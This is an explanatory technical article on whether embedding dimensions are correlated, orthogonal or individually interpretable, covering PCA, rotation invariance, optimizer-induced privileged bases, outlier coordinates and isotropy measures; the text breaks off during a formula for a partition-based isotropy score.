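# Are the dimensions of word and sentence embeddings orthogonal or interpretable?

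## What are the dimensions of an embedding, and what would it mean for them to be orthogonal?

A machine-learning model learns to represent a piece of text, such as a word, sentence or document, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The list usually has hundreds or thousands of entries, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Search engines compare embeddings to find documents that fit a query, and language models convert their input to embeddings before processing it.

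Mathematicians call such a list a vector and each entry a dimension, so a word vector with 300 entries has 300 dimensions. People often ask whether these 300 numbers vary separately or partly repeat each other, and whether a single number means anything by itself. For example, entry 80 might track how concrete a word is. People often combine both questions into "are the dimensions orthogonal?", but "orthogonal" has several meanings here, and none of them is "meaningful".

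### Word vectors, token vectors and sentence embeddings

Word2vec, a method from Google, did much to make word vectors popular. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, trained one form of it, the skip-gram model, to predict which words appear near a given word. The model keeps two vectors for every word, one for its role as the given word and one for its role as a possible neighbour. The probability that word o appears near word i is

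p(o | i) = exp(v′ₒ · vᵢ) / Σ exp(v′ · vᵢ)

where vᵢ is the vector of the given word, v′ₒ is the neighbour vector of o, and the sum runs over the neighbour vectors of the whole vocabulary. The dot stands for the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Training adjusts the numbers until words that really do occur together get high probabilities. With 692,000 words in the vocabulary the full sum is too expensive, so Mikolov and colleagues used cheaper substitutes, which also rest on dot products. Their vectors had 300 entries, or 1,000 in the largest case. Nobody told the model what any entry should stand for, yet arithmetic on whole vectors turned out to make sense: the vector for "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" lies closer to "Paris" than to any other word.

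Word2vec gives each word one vector for all its uses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "bank", whose single vector has to represent both a place that holds money and the side of a river. Language models avoid this problem by using two kinds of vector. They first split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and look up a fixed vector for each token in a table. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) calls this vector "just the starting point", since each layer of the model then updates it using the surrounding text. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, call the fixed vector the static embedding and the updated one the contextualised embedding. They examined RoBERTa-base, a fairly small model whose table has 50,265 tokens with 768 entries each, or about 38.6 million numbers. Static embeddings are more like word2vec's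 vectors than contextualised embeddings are, and a finding about static embeddings may not hold for contextualised ones.

A sentence embedding represents a text as one vector of fixed size. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which a language model processes the text and the resulting token vectors are pooled into one. The model is then trained further on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. This training, called contrastive learning, moves the embeddings of paired texts closer together and those of unrelated texts farther apart. The setup in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) is typical of current practice. It averages the token vectors, rescales each embedding to length 1 and compares embeddings by cosine similarity.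 The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at a right angle.

### Coordinates and concept directions

Word embeddings form a table with one row for each word in the vocabulary and one column for each entry in the vectors. If the vectors have 300 entries, column 80 holds the 80th entry for every word. The "dimensions" of an embedding are these columns, also called coordinates.

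A property of meaning can also correspond to a direction that mixes many columns. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built such directions from pairs of opposites. To get a direction for kindness, they took ten pairs like "kind" and "cruel", subtracted one token vector from the other in each pair, scaled each difference to length 1 and averaged the results. A word's score for kindness is the cosine between its vector and this direction.

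Each coordinate axis is also a direction, so a concept direction could in principle align with one, but nothing in the training procedure makes this happen. Musil (2019) points out in *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* that a single coordinate has no fixed interpretation across training runs because the starting values are random.

### What "orthogonal" can mean

The axes of an embedding are orthogonal by definition. Axis 1 is the vector (1, 0, 0, …) and axis 2 is (0, 1, 0, …), so their dot product is 0 regardless of what the model learned. The same is true of any table of numbers, even random ones, so we can't learn anything about language from this kind of orthogonality.

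A more substantive claim is that the values in different columns are uncorrelated. To check this for coordinates 1 and 2, we subtract each coordinate's mean from its value for each word, multiply the two deviations, and average the products over all the words. This average is the covariance. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means the two coordinates have no linear relation across the vocabulary.

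Many papers call uncorrelated coordinates "orthogonal". This is geometrically accurate if each coordinate's column of values is treated as a vector and centered by subtracting its mean, because two centered columns have zero covariance exactly when they are perpendicular. The equivalence fails without subtracting the means. Suppose four words have the values 1, 1, 3, 3 on one coordinate and 1, 3, 1, 3 on another. Their correlation is 0, but the dot product of the raw columns is 16, so the raw columns are far from perpendicular.

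Concept directions can also be perpendicular, meaning that the cosine between them is 0. Words' scores along two perpendicular directions can still be correlated, so Kozlowski and colleagues computed both the cosine between each pair of their directions and the correlation between words' scores on them.

The two are easy to compare when there are only two coordinates. Give both a variance of 1 and let their correlation be r. For directions u = (u₁, u₂) and v = (v₁, v₂), the covariance between the words' projections on u and on v is

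u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + r(u₁v₂ + u₂v₁)

The first two terms are the dot product of the directions, and the rest depends on the data. If r is 0, perpendicular directions always have uncorrelated projections. If r is 0.6, however, neither property implies the other. The axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but projections onto them have a correlation of 0.6. The directions (1, 0) and (−0.6, 1) have uncorrelated projections but meet at about 121 degrees.

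Angles also depend on the relative scale of the coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort measured quantities by the transformations that leave them unchanged. Rotation and uniform rescaling preserve angles, but unequal stretching can change them. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but doubling the first coordinate turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. Anyone claiming that two concepts are perpendicular therefore needs a reason to prefer one scaling over another. Some researchers adjust the scaling deliberately. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) measures angles with an inner product (a generalised dot product) that corrects for the covariance of the vectors at a model's output end, on the grounds that correlations in the data distort ordinary angles. The number of coordinates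 also limits how many directions can all be perpendicular to one another, so a space with 300 coordinates has room for only 300.

Statistical independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Two coordinates are independent when knowing the value of one gives no information about the value of the other. Independent coordinates are always uncorrelated, provided their variances are finite, but uncorrelated coordinates can still have a strong nonlinear relationship. For example, if one coordinate takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the other is its square, their covariance is 0 because the negative and positive contributions cancel, yet the first value determines the second. The two conditions are equivalent when the coordinates jointly follow a normal distribution (the multi-dimensional bell curve), which real embeddings may or may not come close to.

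### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis, or PCA, is the standard tool for finding out how much a set of coordinates overlaps. It replaces the old axes with new ones. The first new axis points in the direction along which the data vary most. Each later axis points in the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are as many new axes as old ones. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that these directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the square table that lists the covariance of every pair of coordinates. The matching eigenvalues are the variances along those directions.

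Two coordinates are enough to see it work. Call them x and y, rescale each to mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.6. The covariance matrix then has 1s on its diagonal and 0.6 in the other two places. An axis at angle θ to the x-axis gives each word the score x cos θ + y sin θ, and the variance of that score works out as

cos²θ + sin²θ + 2 × 0.6 × sin θ cos θ = 1 + 0.6 sin 2θ

The variance is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals 1.6, and smallest at 135 degrees, where it equals 0.4. These two values are the eigenvalues. They add up to 2, the total variance of the original pair, so the first component carries 1.6/2, or 80 percent, of the variance. The components are (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, up to an arbitrary sign. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of x and y, which is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees has removed the correlation.

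The same sum for other correlations gives:

| Correlation of x and y | Eigenvalues | Share of the first component | Correlation of the components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 and 0.7 | 65% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 and 0.4 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 and 0.1 | 95% | 0 |

The last column is the same in every row because principal components are uncorrelated by construction, whatever the data. Uncorrelated principal components are therefore no evidence that an embedding's original coordinates were uncorrelated. The eigenvalues do provide evidence, because they spread further apart the more correlated the original coordinates were. In the top row, where the original coordinates were uncorrelated, the eigenvalues are equal and PCA has no basis for choosing one pair of axes over another. With 300 rescaled coordinates, the eigenvalues add up to 300, and each component's share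 of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by 300.

The rescaling matters for that reading because PCA ranks directions by variance. Jolliffe and Cadima warn that changing the units of one variable but not the others changes the results. Without rescaling, two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 1.6 and 0.4 would produce the same eigenvalues as the correlated pair above.

Principal components are also a special case because their directions are perpendicular and the scores along them are uncorrelated. This may be partly why people use "orthogonal" for either property. But the scores need not be independent. Musil applied PCA to the word vectors of a network trained to tell positive from negative film reviews in Czech. The first component ran from negative words to positive ones, and the second tracked intensity. Plotted on these two components, the words formed a triangle, because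 strongly negative and strongly positive words are both intense, while mild words sit in the middle. The two components are uncorrelated, but you can still infer a good deal about a word's score on one from its score on the other.

### Why orthogonal coordinates need not be readable

Height and weight are correlated, since taller people tend to be heavier, but it is clear what each one measures. Jolliffe and Cadima give a more extreme example from palaeontology, with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. Two measurements of width and one of height correlate with one another at 0.944 or more, yet each is easy to interpret. PCA on all nine measurements produces a first component that averages them and represents overall size, and a second that contrasts length with height and width and so describes shape. The first component accounts for 78.8 percent of the variance and the second for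 16.7 percent.

The uncorrelated components in that example are also readable, but uncorrelated components often aren't. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) starts with eleven named quality scores for 460,000 web documents, including completeness, knowledge depth and knowledge richness. Most of the correlations between scores are below 0.5, but nearly every score correlates with the others to some degree. PCA removes all of these correlations, but each resulting component blends several scores, and the paper advises against reading the components as single semantic dimensions. PCA uses the variances and covariances of the columns, not their meanings, so a component is readable only if a meaningful property happens to line up with a direction of high variance.

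Individual coordinates can be hard to interpret even when the concepts are perfectly separate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features in two dimensions. If each feature lies along its own axis, each coordinate measures exactly one feature. If both features are rotated by 45 degrees, each coordinate responds to both, even though the two directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

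Suppose a word's features are pleasantness, p, and concreteness, c. After a 45-degree rotation, the coordinates become (p − c)/√2 and (p + c)/√2. A word that is pleasant but neutral on concreteness, with p = 1 and c = 0, moves to (0.71, 0.71). A word that is concrete but neutral on pleasantness, with p = 0 and c = 1, moves to (−0.71, 0.71). Both score high on the second coordinate, so a list of its top words might include "holiday" and "brick", and a reader would struggle to name what they share. If p and c are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the new coordinates are also uncorrelated. They would then meet every criterion for orthogonality short of independence, but neither would be interpretable.

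If the variances are unequal, the same rotation creates correlation. Suppose pleasantness has a variance of 1.6 and concreteness 0.4, with no correlation between them. The two mixed coordinates then each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is (1.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.6, which is the reverse of the PCA example. A correlation between coordinates therefore doesn't prove that the underlying properties of meaning are correlated in language, since it can come from the angle of the axes alone. PCA would recover pleasantness and concreteness in this case because their variances differ. If the variances were equal, PCA could not distinguish the interpretable rotation from any other.

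## Does training give each coordinate a fixed meaning?

Rotating an embedding can make readable coordinates unreadable without losing any information. For coordinate 80 to have a fixed meaning, training has to favour one set of axes over all its rotated versions. The standard objectives for word vectors don't do this, because they depend only on dot products between word vectors and context vectors (the usual name for word2vec's neighbour vectors).

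### Different vectors can fit a text equally well

Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, work out what follows from this. Take any invertible matrix C, meaning that another matrix, C⁻¹, undoes its effect. Multiply every word vector v by C and every context vector u, laid out as a row, by C⁻¹. The new dot product is

(uᵀC⁻¹)(Cv) = uᵀv

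which is the old one. The model makes the same predictions and has the same training loss, even though every number in both tables may have changed. The argument covers word2vec, GloVe (which fits dot products to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts) and latent semantic analysis, an older method that approximates a table of word counts by the product of two smaller tables. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, prove the same result for skip-gram with negative sampling, a common and cheap way to train word2vec. With K coordinates, C has K × K entries. A 300-coordinate embedding therefore has 90,000 degrees of freedom that the training text does nothing to settle.

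Two coordinates are enough for an example. Let C have the rows (1, 0) and (0.75, 1), so that it keeps a word's first coordinate and adds three quarters of it to the second. Its inverse has the rows (1, 0) and (−0.75, 1), which turns a context vector (u₁, u₂) into (u₁ − 0.75u₂, u₂). With some invented vectors:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Word vector of "cat" | (4, 0) | (4, 3) |
| Word vector of "tax" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
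| Context vector of "old" | (2, 4) | (−1, 4) |
| Dot product of "cat" and "old" | 8 | 8 |
| Dot product of "tax" and "old" | 4 | 4 |
| Cosine of "cat" and "tax" | 0 | 0.6 |

Both dot products with "old" stay the same, so the predictions don't change. But the cosine between "cat" and "tax" rises from 0 to 0.6.

The objective doesn't determine the correlation between the coordinates either. Suppose that across the whole vocabulary the two original coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. After the change, their covariance is 0.75 and the second coordinate has a variance of 1 + 0.75² = 1.5625, or a standard deviation of 1.25. The correlation is therefore 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, and the objective doesn't favor 0 over 0.6. As long as no coordinate is an exact linear combination of the others, some C makes every correlation zero without changing the fit. So the correlations measured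 in a real file of word vectors depend on the starting values and the path of training as well as on the text.

### Rotation and stretching

Orthogonal transformations (rotations and mirror images) and uniform rescaling keep all cosines the same. Carrington and colleagues show that no other invertible maps do, apart from combinations of these. With 300 coordinates, rotations account for 44,850 of the 90,000 degrees of freedom and uniform scaling for one more. The remaining 45,149 change the cosines.

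Cosines and correlations react to different changes, as the following table shows. It assumes that the context vectors always change to compensate.

| Change to the word vectors | Training loss | Cosines between words | Correlations between coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the coordinates | Same | Same | Same values in new places |
| Stretch coordinates by different positive factors | Same | Change | Same |
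| Rotate | Same | Same | Change, unless the vectors vary equally in all directions |
| Apply another invertible map | Same | Usually change | Usually change |

Stretching the coordinates matters in practice because researchers often judge word vectors by how well their cosines match human similarity ratings. Carrington and colleagues searched for the stretching factors that gave the best match for 300-coordinate vectors. On the standard WordSim-353 test, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.700 to 0.797 for word2vec and from 0.601 to 0.679 for GloVe. They tuned the factors on the test pairs themselves, so the gain would probably be smaller on new pairs. Still, the stretched vectors fit the training text as well as the originals, so part of a measured difference between two embedding methods may come from an arbitrary choice of scale.

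Modern sentence embeddings are more constrained when contrastive training compares texts by cosine, because stretching some coordinates more than others affects the loss. Rotating all the embeddings together doesn't change the loss, so the objective still doesn't determine the axes or the correlations between coordinates.

### What happens when the same model is trained again

Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, tested this by training word2vec, GloVe and the related method fastText 128 times each on shuffled copies of Wikipedia, in seven languages. Runs can differ because of random starting vectors, the order of the documents and the random skipping of frequent words. Each run's vectors had a random orientation, so directly comparing the vectors for "cat" from two runs, or just their 80th entries, is meaningless.

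Cosines within a run were much steadier. In the first three word2vec runs on English, the cosine of "cat" and "dog" was 0.6805, 0.6840 and 0.6782. Rotation doesn't change cosines or distances between words, so both can be compared across runs. They still vary somewhat, and the variation can matter. FastText's score on a Finnish analogy test ranged from 38.6 to 47.4 across the 128 runs, while its English score stayed between 73.7 and 74.8. Analogy tests rely on distances or cosines, so rotation can't explain the Finnish spread, and the words' positions relative to one another must have differed between runs.

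The same freedom makes averaging coordinates over runs a bad idea unless the runs are aligned first. Flipping the sign of every word and context vector leaves the fit unchanged, so for each solution where coordinate 80 of "cat" is 0.3, an equally good one has −0.3. Yrjänäinen and colleagues point out that the average over all equally good solutions is zero.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared the residual streams of nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small open model, that differed in their random seed. The residual stream holds each token's contextualised embedding as the layers add to it. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector as a combination of a few learned features, on one version and applied it to the others. In the deeper layers, it did worse than always guessing the average vector. After one rotation was fitted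 for each pair of models at each layer, it explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance.

Even after rotation, the match was incomplete, and the strength of individual features across texts correlated between versions at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average, depending on the layer. The axes also drifted within a single training run. The best-fitting rotation between steps 3,000 and 143,000 was about half as far from "no rotation" as the one between two separate models.

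McCann concludes that the rotations between models are statistically indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. Two of the tests behind this conclusion, which measure the rotation's size and its eigenvalues, would give almost the same result if the models shared the same axes in a shuffled order. In the more relevant test, the best reordering of the coordinates brought the models only about 7 percent closer, which McCann attributes to chance. This result rules out a strong match between individual coordinates, but the test could easily miss a weak one.

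### What can single out particular axes

Even when the training objective leaves the choice of axes open, several common additions to training can narrow it to different degrees.

*Regularisation* adds a penalty for large numbers, usually L2, which penalises the sum of squared entries. For the three vectors in the "cat" and "tax" example, that sum is 37 before the change and 43 after it, so the two solutions are no longer equally good. But rotating the vectors doesn't change the sum, so L2 still leaves every rotated version equally good. Yrjänäinen and colleagues stress this point against an earlier claim that L2 solves the problem.

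By contrast, a penalty on absolute values can change when vectors are rotated. The absolute values in (1, 0) add up to 1, but rotating the vector by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), whose absolute values add up to 1.41. The penalty favours sparse vectors, whose entries are mostly zero, and therefore favours some axes over others. Requiring all entries to be non-negative also restricts rotation, since rotating (0, 1) by the same 45 degrees gives (−0.71, 0.71), which has a negative entry. Some methods for producing readable dimensions use these constraints.

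Adding constraints can also fix the axes. Yrjänäinen and colleagues hold the context vectors of K words at preset values and prove that this leaves exactly one solution for each set of predictions, without limiting what the model can express. The preset values could also make the coordinates interpretable. In skip-gram with negative sampling, the dot product of a word vector and a context vector is the model's log-odds that the pair is a real co-occurrence rather than a random one. If the context vector for "sugar" has a 1 in place 80 and 0 everywhere else, coordinate 80 of any word's vector is that word's log-odds of appearing near "sugar". Yrjänäinen and colleagues instead took their preset values from an earlier fit, which makes the coordinates unique but no easier to interpret. Carrington and colleagues get a unique solution by requiring perpendicular columns, sorting them by size and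 choosing their signs, but as with principal components, the resulting coordinates may not be meaningful.

Normalisation layers rescale the vectors inside a language model. Dividing a vector by its length treats all directions alike, but many models then multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor, called a gain. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists these gains, along with a frozen output table that shares its values with the input table, among the things that stop the neighbouring weights from absorbing a rotation. However, the gains may not tie the model firmly to particular coordinates. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) note in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one can fold the gains into the weight matrix that follows without changing the model's output.

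The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, can also favour certain axes. Plain gradient descent does not, because rotating the starting weights only rotates the weights at every later step. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) describes how a transformer, the standard design for language models, and its rotated copy give identical outputs at every step when plain gradient descent trains them on the same data in the same order.

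Adam, the most widely used optimizer for language models, lacks this property. It divides each coordinate's update by a running estimate of the size of that coordinate's gradients. Suppose the gradient is (4, 3). Adam's first step changes both coordinates by the same amount, so it moves in the direction (-1, -1). If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the gradient, the gradient's coordinates become (5, 0), and Adam's first step moves directly against the gradient. The direction of the step therefore depends on the choice of axes.

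Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, reports that rotating the initial weights rotates the trained weights in the same way under gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo, but not under Adam, RMSProp, Lion or Adafactor. With Adam, this correspondence holds only for reordering coordinates and flipping their signs. Singh trained two copies of a transformer whose attention weights differed by a rotation but computed the same function. Under Adam, the copies diverged on the first step, and by the end of training their combined attention weights differed by 56 percent. GloVe's standard optimizer, AdaGrad, also scales each coordinate separately, so in principle its word vectors could have preferred axes too.

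### Preferred axes in language models

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They averaged the residual-stream vectors over the tokens of each of 627 sentences, much as simple sentence-embedding methods do. They matched each coordinate of one model to the best-correlated coordinate in another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. Then they randomly rotated a model's vectors and repeated the matching. If the original axes were arbitrary, rotation should not change the correlations on average.

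Rotating the axes made a small but consistent difference. Averaged over 12 pairs of models, the correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation, and it was higher with the original axes in every pair. For two Pythia models that differed only in their seed, the correlation with the original axes was 0.30. The original axes also matched human ratings of words slightly better than rotated ones did. This held in 11 of 12 models for ratings of sight, touch and other senses, and in 9 of 12 for ratings of pleasantness and other emotional qualities.

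In every comparison, though, the best possible rotation did even better than the original axes, usually by a wide margin. De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical" and caution that a preferred axis needn't stand for a single feature. The preference was close to zero before training and grew during training, so it is mostly learned. They suggest the Adam optimizer as a possible cause. The original axes' small advantage is compatible with McCann's near-random rotations, since a few hundredths of correlation would barely show in McCann's tests. De Varda and colleagues left out the fixed token table, so their result doesn't directly apply to static embeddings.

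### Outlier coordinates

A few coordinates in transformers have very large values, which is a more visible sign of preferred axes. Researchers call these outlier coordinates, or massive activations in extreme cases, where the values can be hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. This would be surprising if the axes were arbitrary, because a large feature pointing in a random direction would be spread thinly over all the coordinates.

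McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, asked which coordinates end up in this role. They compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed in their random seed:

| Version | Three largest coordinates |
|---|---|
| Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

The three lists have nothing in common. Within one Pythia-410m run, however, the eventual top three were already in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. In McClendon and colleagues' smaller model, the top three were the same for ten unrelated passages of text. So training does make some coordinates special, but which ones depends on chance.

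A coordinate can stand out without having a meaning. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations occur in only a few tokens, appear in early layers and vanish near the end of the model. They keep the vectors of those tokens nearly constant, so they work more like built-in settings than a record of the text's content. Changing the normalisation removed them without hurting the model's performance. Some outliers do have a recognisable function. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which outlier coordinates of the last layer help to predict frequent tokens.

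Much of the evidence on where outliers come from points to the optimizer. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 1,280 coordinates, of which 20 to 60 were outliers in a typical layer. They measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. The kurtosis of the model's vectors was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. Removing the coordinate-specific parts of the normalisation layers didn't get rid of the outliers. Versions trained with random rotations between the layers and the residual stream had no outliers in the stream and performed as well as the original, so the model didn't need its axes. Elhage and colleagues considered the Adam optimizer the most likely cause, but not a proven one.

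Later experiments changed the optimizer itself. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, reproduced the outliers in a model with 12 million parameters and found no preferred axes when they replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced a version of Adam that does its scaling in rotated axes, which practically eliminated the outliers. McClendon and colleagues cite a model with 1.4 billion parameters whose developers chose an optimizer without preferred axes and avoided the usual outliers. *S2D* (2026) reviews such results and calls the extreme sizes preventable artifacts of the optimizer. But McClendon and colleagues found that weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, also controls how large the values grow.

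### What a claim about coordinate 80 can mean

Suppose coordinate 80 of a published set of word vectors tracks concreteness. Anyone who downloads the same file can check this, but it is a fact about that file. If the publisher trained the vectors again with a new seed, concreteness might be just as easy to find, but most likely as a direction that mixes many coordinates. Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, reaches the same conclusion for embeddings of categories such as those in health records, and advises interpreting relationships between vectors instead of coordinate values.

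Claiming that a coordinate has the same meaning beyond one embedding file requires a reason why training would assign the same property to the same coordinate each time. Fixed context vectors would provide one. Adam doesn't, because it works the same way however the coordinates are ordered. At best, it could make some coordinate track concreteness, but it couldn't determine that this would be coordinate 80.

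## How are correlations between coordinates measured, and what would orthogonal ones look like?

Training objectives don't determine the correlations between coordinates, so researchers have to measure them for each set of embeddings. They use several measures, and the same embeddings can look almost uncorrelated on one and strongly correlated on another. They also need a baseline for comparison, because even unrelated coordinates show some correlation in any finite list of words.

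### The correlation matrix

The correlation matrix is a square table with the correlation of every pair of coordinates. If zᵢ(w) is the value of coordinate i for word w, standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, and there are N words, the entry in row i and column j is

rᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ zᵢ(w) zⱼ(w)

where the sum runs over all the words. The diagonal contains only 1s, because every coordinate correlates perfectly with itself. With 300 coordinates, that leaves 300 × 299/2 = 44,850 different pairs, which researchers usually summarise with a histogram or an average.

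In *Why PairDiff works?*, Hakami, Bollegala and Hayashi (2017) drew such histograms for six sets of 50-dimensional word vectors. They wanted to explain why the difference between two word vectors represents the relation between the words so well, and their proof assumes that the coordinates are uncorrelated. The vectors came from GloVe, the two forms of word2vec, latent semantic analysis, hierarchical sparse coding, and a topic model that describes each word by its distribution over topics. In all six histograms, the correlations lay in a narrow range around an average of almost zero, and Hakami and colleagues concluded that their assumption holds.

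An average correlation near zero is weak evidence that coordinates are uncorrelated, because the sign of a coordinate is arbitrary, and flipping it reverses the sign of all that coordinate's correlations with the others. Suppose 50 coordinates all correlate with one another at 0.5. After flipping 25 of them, the average correlation is about −0.01, although every pair still has a correlation of either 0.5 or −0.5.

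Hakami and colleagues also averaged the absolute values, which avoids this problem. The highest average was 0.082, for sparse coding, which they call a mild violation of their assumption. It is still about ten times what unrelated coordinates would produce by chance with 10,000 words. Low correlations are expected for latent semantic analysis, because its columns are perpendicular by construction. In the topic model, each word's entries add up to 1, so a word that scores higher on one topic must score lower on others, which builds in a slight negative correlation. Small correlations may not matter much for Hakami and colleagues' own purpose. When they trained a general formula for combining two word vectors, it converged to simple subtraction for all six sets, including sparse coding.

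### Summarising the eigenvalues

The same average correlation could come from thousands of tiny correlations caused by one weak tendency that every coordinate shares, or from a few coordinates that are near copies of each other while the rest are unrelated. The eigenvalues from PCA help to tell these cases apart. For n standardised coordinates, the eigenvalues, ordered from largest (λ₁) to smallest (λₙ), add up to n. If no coordinates are correlated, they all equal 1.

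The eigenvalue ratio, λ₁/λₙ, compares the largest variance in any direction with the smallest. It is 1 for uncorrelated coordinates and has no upper limit, since λₙ is 0 whenever one coordinate is an exact linear combination of others. Some papers use the inverse, λₙ/λ₁, so readers need to know which eigenvalue is the numerator to interpret a ratio. *Reliable Measures of Spread in High Dimensional Latent Spaces* (2022), for example, uses a ratio that is higher when the spread is more even. A normal distribution in 100 dimensions scores 0.78, while a set of symmetric clusters scores 0.0001.

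Another common summary is the number of components needed to account for 95 percent of the variance. We add up the eigenvalues, starting from the largest, until the total reaches 0.95n. A low count means a few directions account for most of the variance.

The participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

If D of the eigenvalues are equal and the rest are 0, the participation ratio is D. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe it as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues, because one more tiny eigenvalue barely changes it. For standardised coordinates, the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries in the correlation matrix. This gives

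PR = n / (1 + (n − 1)q)

where q is the average squared correlation between different coordinates. So we can get the participation ratio from the histogram without doing PCA. In Hakami and colleagues' sparse-coding vectors, q must be at least 0.082², or 0.0067, which puts the participation ratio below 38 out of a possible 50.

### Why the measures disagree

Suppose we have 300 standardised coordinates and every pair has a correlation of 0.05. Most people would call that negligible. But all 300 coordinates tend to rise and fall together slightly, and the direction that weights them equally collects this shared variation. Its variance is

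1 + 299 × 0.05 = 15.95

which is the largest eigenvalue. The other 299 eigenvalues are equal by symmetry and share the remaining 284.05, so each is 0.95. The eigenvalue ratio is 15.95/0.95, or about 17, and the participation ratio is 90,000/524.25, or about 172.

The number of components needed to explain 95 percent of the variance is 285 in both cases. Their eigenvalues must sum to at least 285, which takes 285 components if every eigenvalue is 1. In the correlated case, the first component contributes 15.95, and the remaining 269.05 takes another 284 components at 0.95 each. The large first component reduces the count by about 15, but the other eigenvalues are 5 percent smaller, which cancels the reduction.

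Other patterns of correlation affect the measures differently. The third column of the table below has 150 separate pairs of coordinates, with a correlation of 0.6 within each pair and none between pairs. In the last column, one coordinate is an exact copy of another and everything else is uncorrelated.

| Measure | No correlation | All pairs at 0.05 | 150 pairs at 0.6 | One exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
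| Average absolute correlation | 0 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 1 | 15.95 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Eigenvalue ratio | 1 | 16.8 | 4 | Infinite |
| Participation ratio | 300 | 172 | 221 | 298 |
| Components for 95% of variance | 285 | 285 | 263 | 284 |

The 150 pairs look far more orthogonal than the set with 0.05 everywhere when measured by average correlation, but less orthogonal when measured by the 95 percent count. A single duplicated coordinate gives the worst eigenvalue ratio but hardly affects the other measures. A large λ₁ points to variation that many coordinates share, and a small λₙ means that some combination of coordinates hardly varies. The 95 percent count falls noticeably only when many eigenvalues are small. Because these measures detect different kinds of correlation, reporting only one can miss the other kinds.

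### Isotropy scores

Many papers on language models measure isotropy instead of correlation. A set of vectors is isotropic if it spreads equally in all directions, so that every coordinate has the same variance and no two are correlated. Coordinates can therefore be uncorrelated but not isotropic if their variances differ.

The most common isotropy score is based on the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors. Once each vector is rescaled to length 1, this average is the squared length of the mean vector, so it measures how far the vectors lean in a common direction, not how their coordinates vary together. An average near 1 supposedly means that the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, and an average near 0 that they spread out evenly. If a large number of uncorrelated coordinates each have variance 1 and mean m, the average cosine is close to m²/(m² + 1), which is 0 for m = 0 and 0.9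 for m = 3, even though the correlations are zero in both cases.

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) tested this score and several others on artificial data in *IsoScore*. For two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, their version of the cosine score, which is 1 minus the average cosine, was 0.99 out of 1, or almost perfectly isotropic. They also found that the mean vector of GPT-2's contextualised embeddings has entries from −32 to 198. If every other coordinate had mean 0 and variance 1, the entry of 198 alone would raise the average cosine to about 0.98. A high average cosine in a transformer may therefore come from a single outlier coordinate.

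The partition score uses a different formula. For a direction c of length 1, let

Z(c) = Σ exp(c · x)

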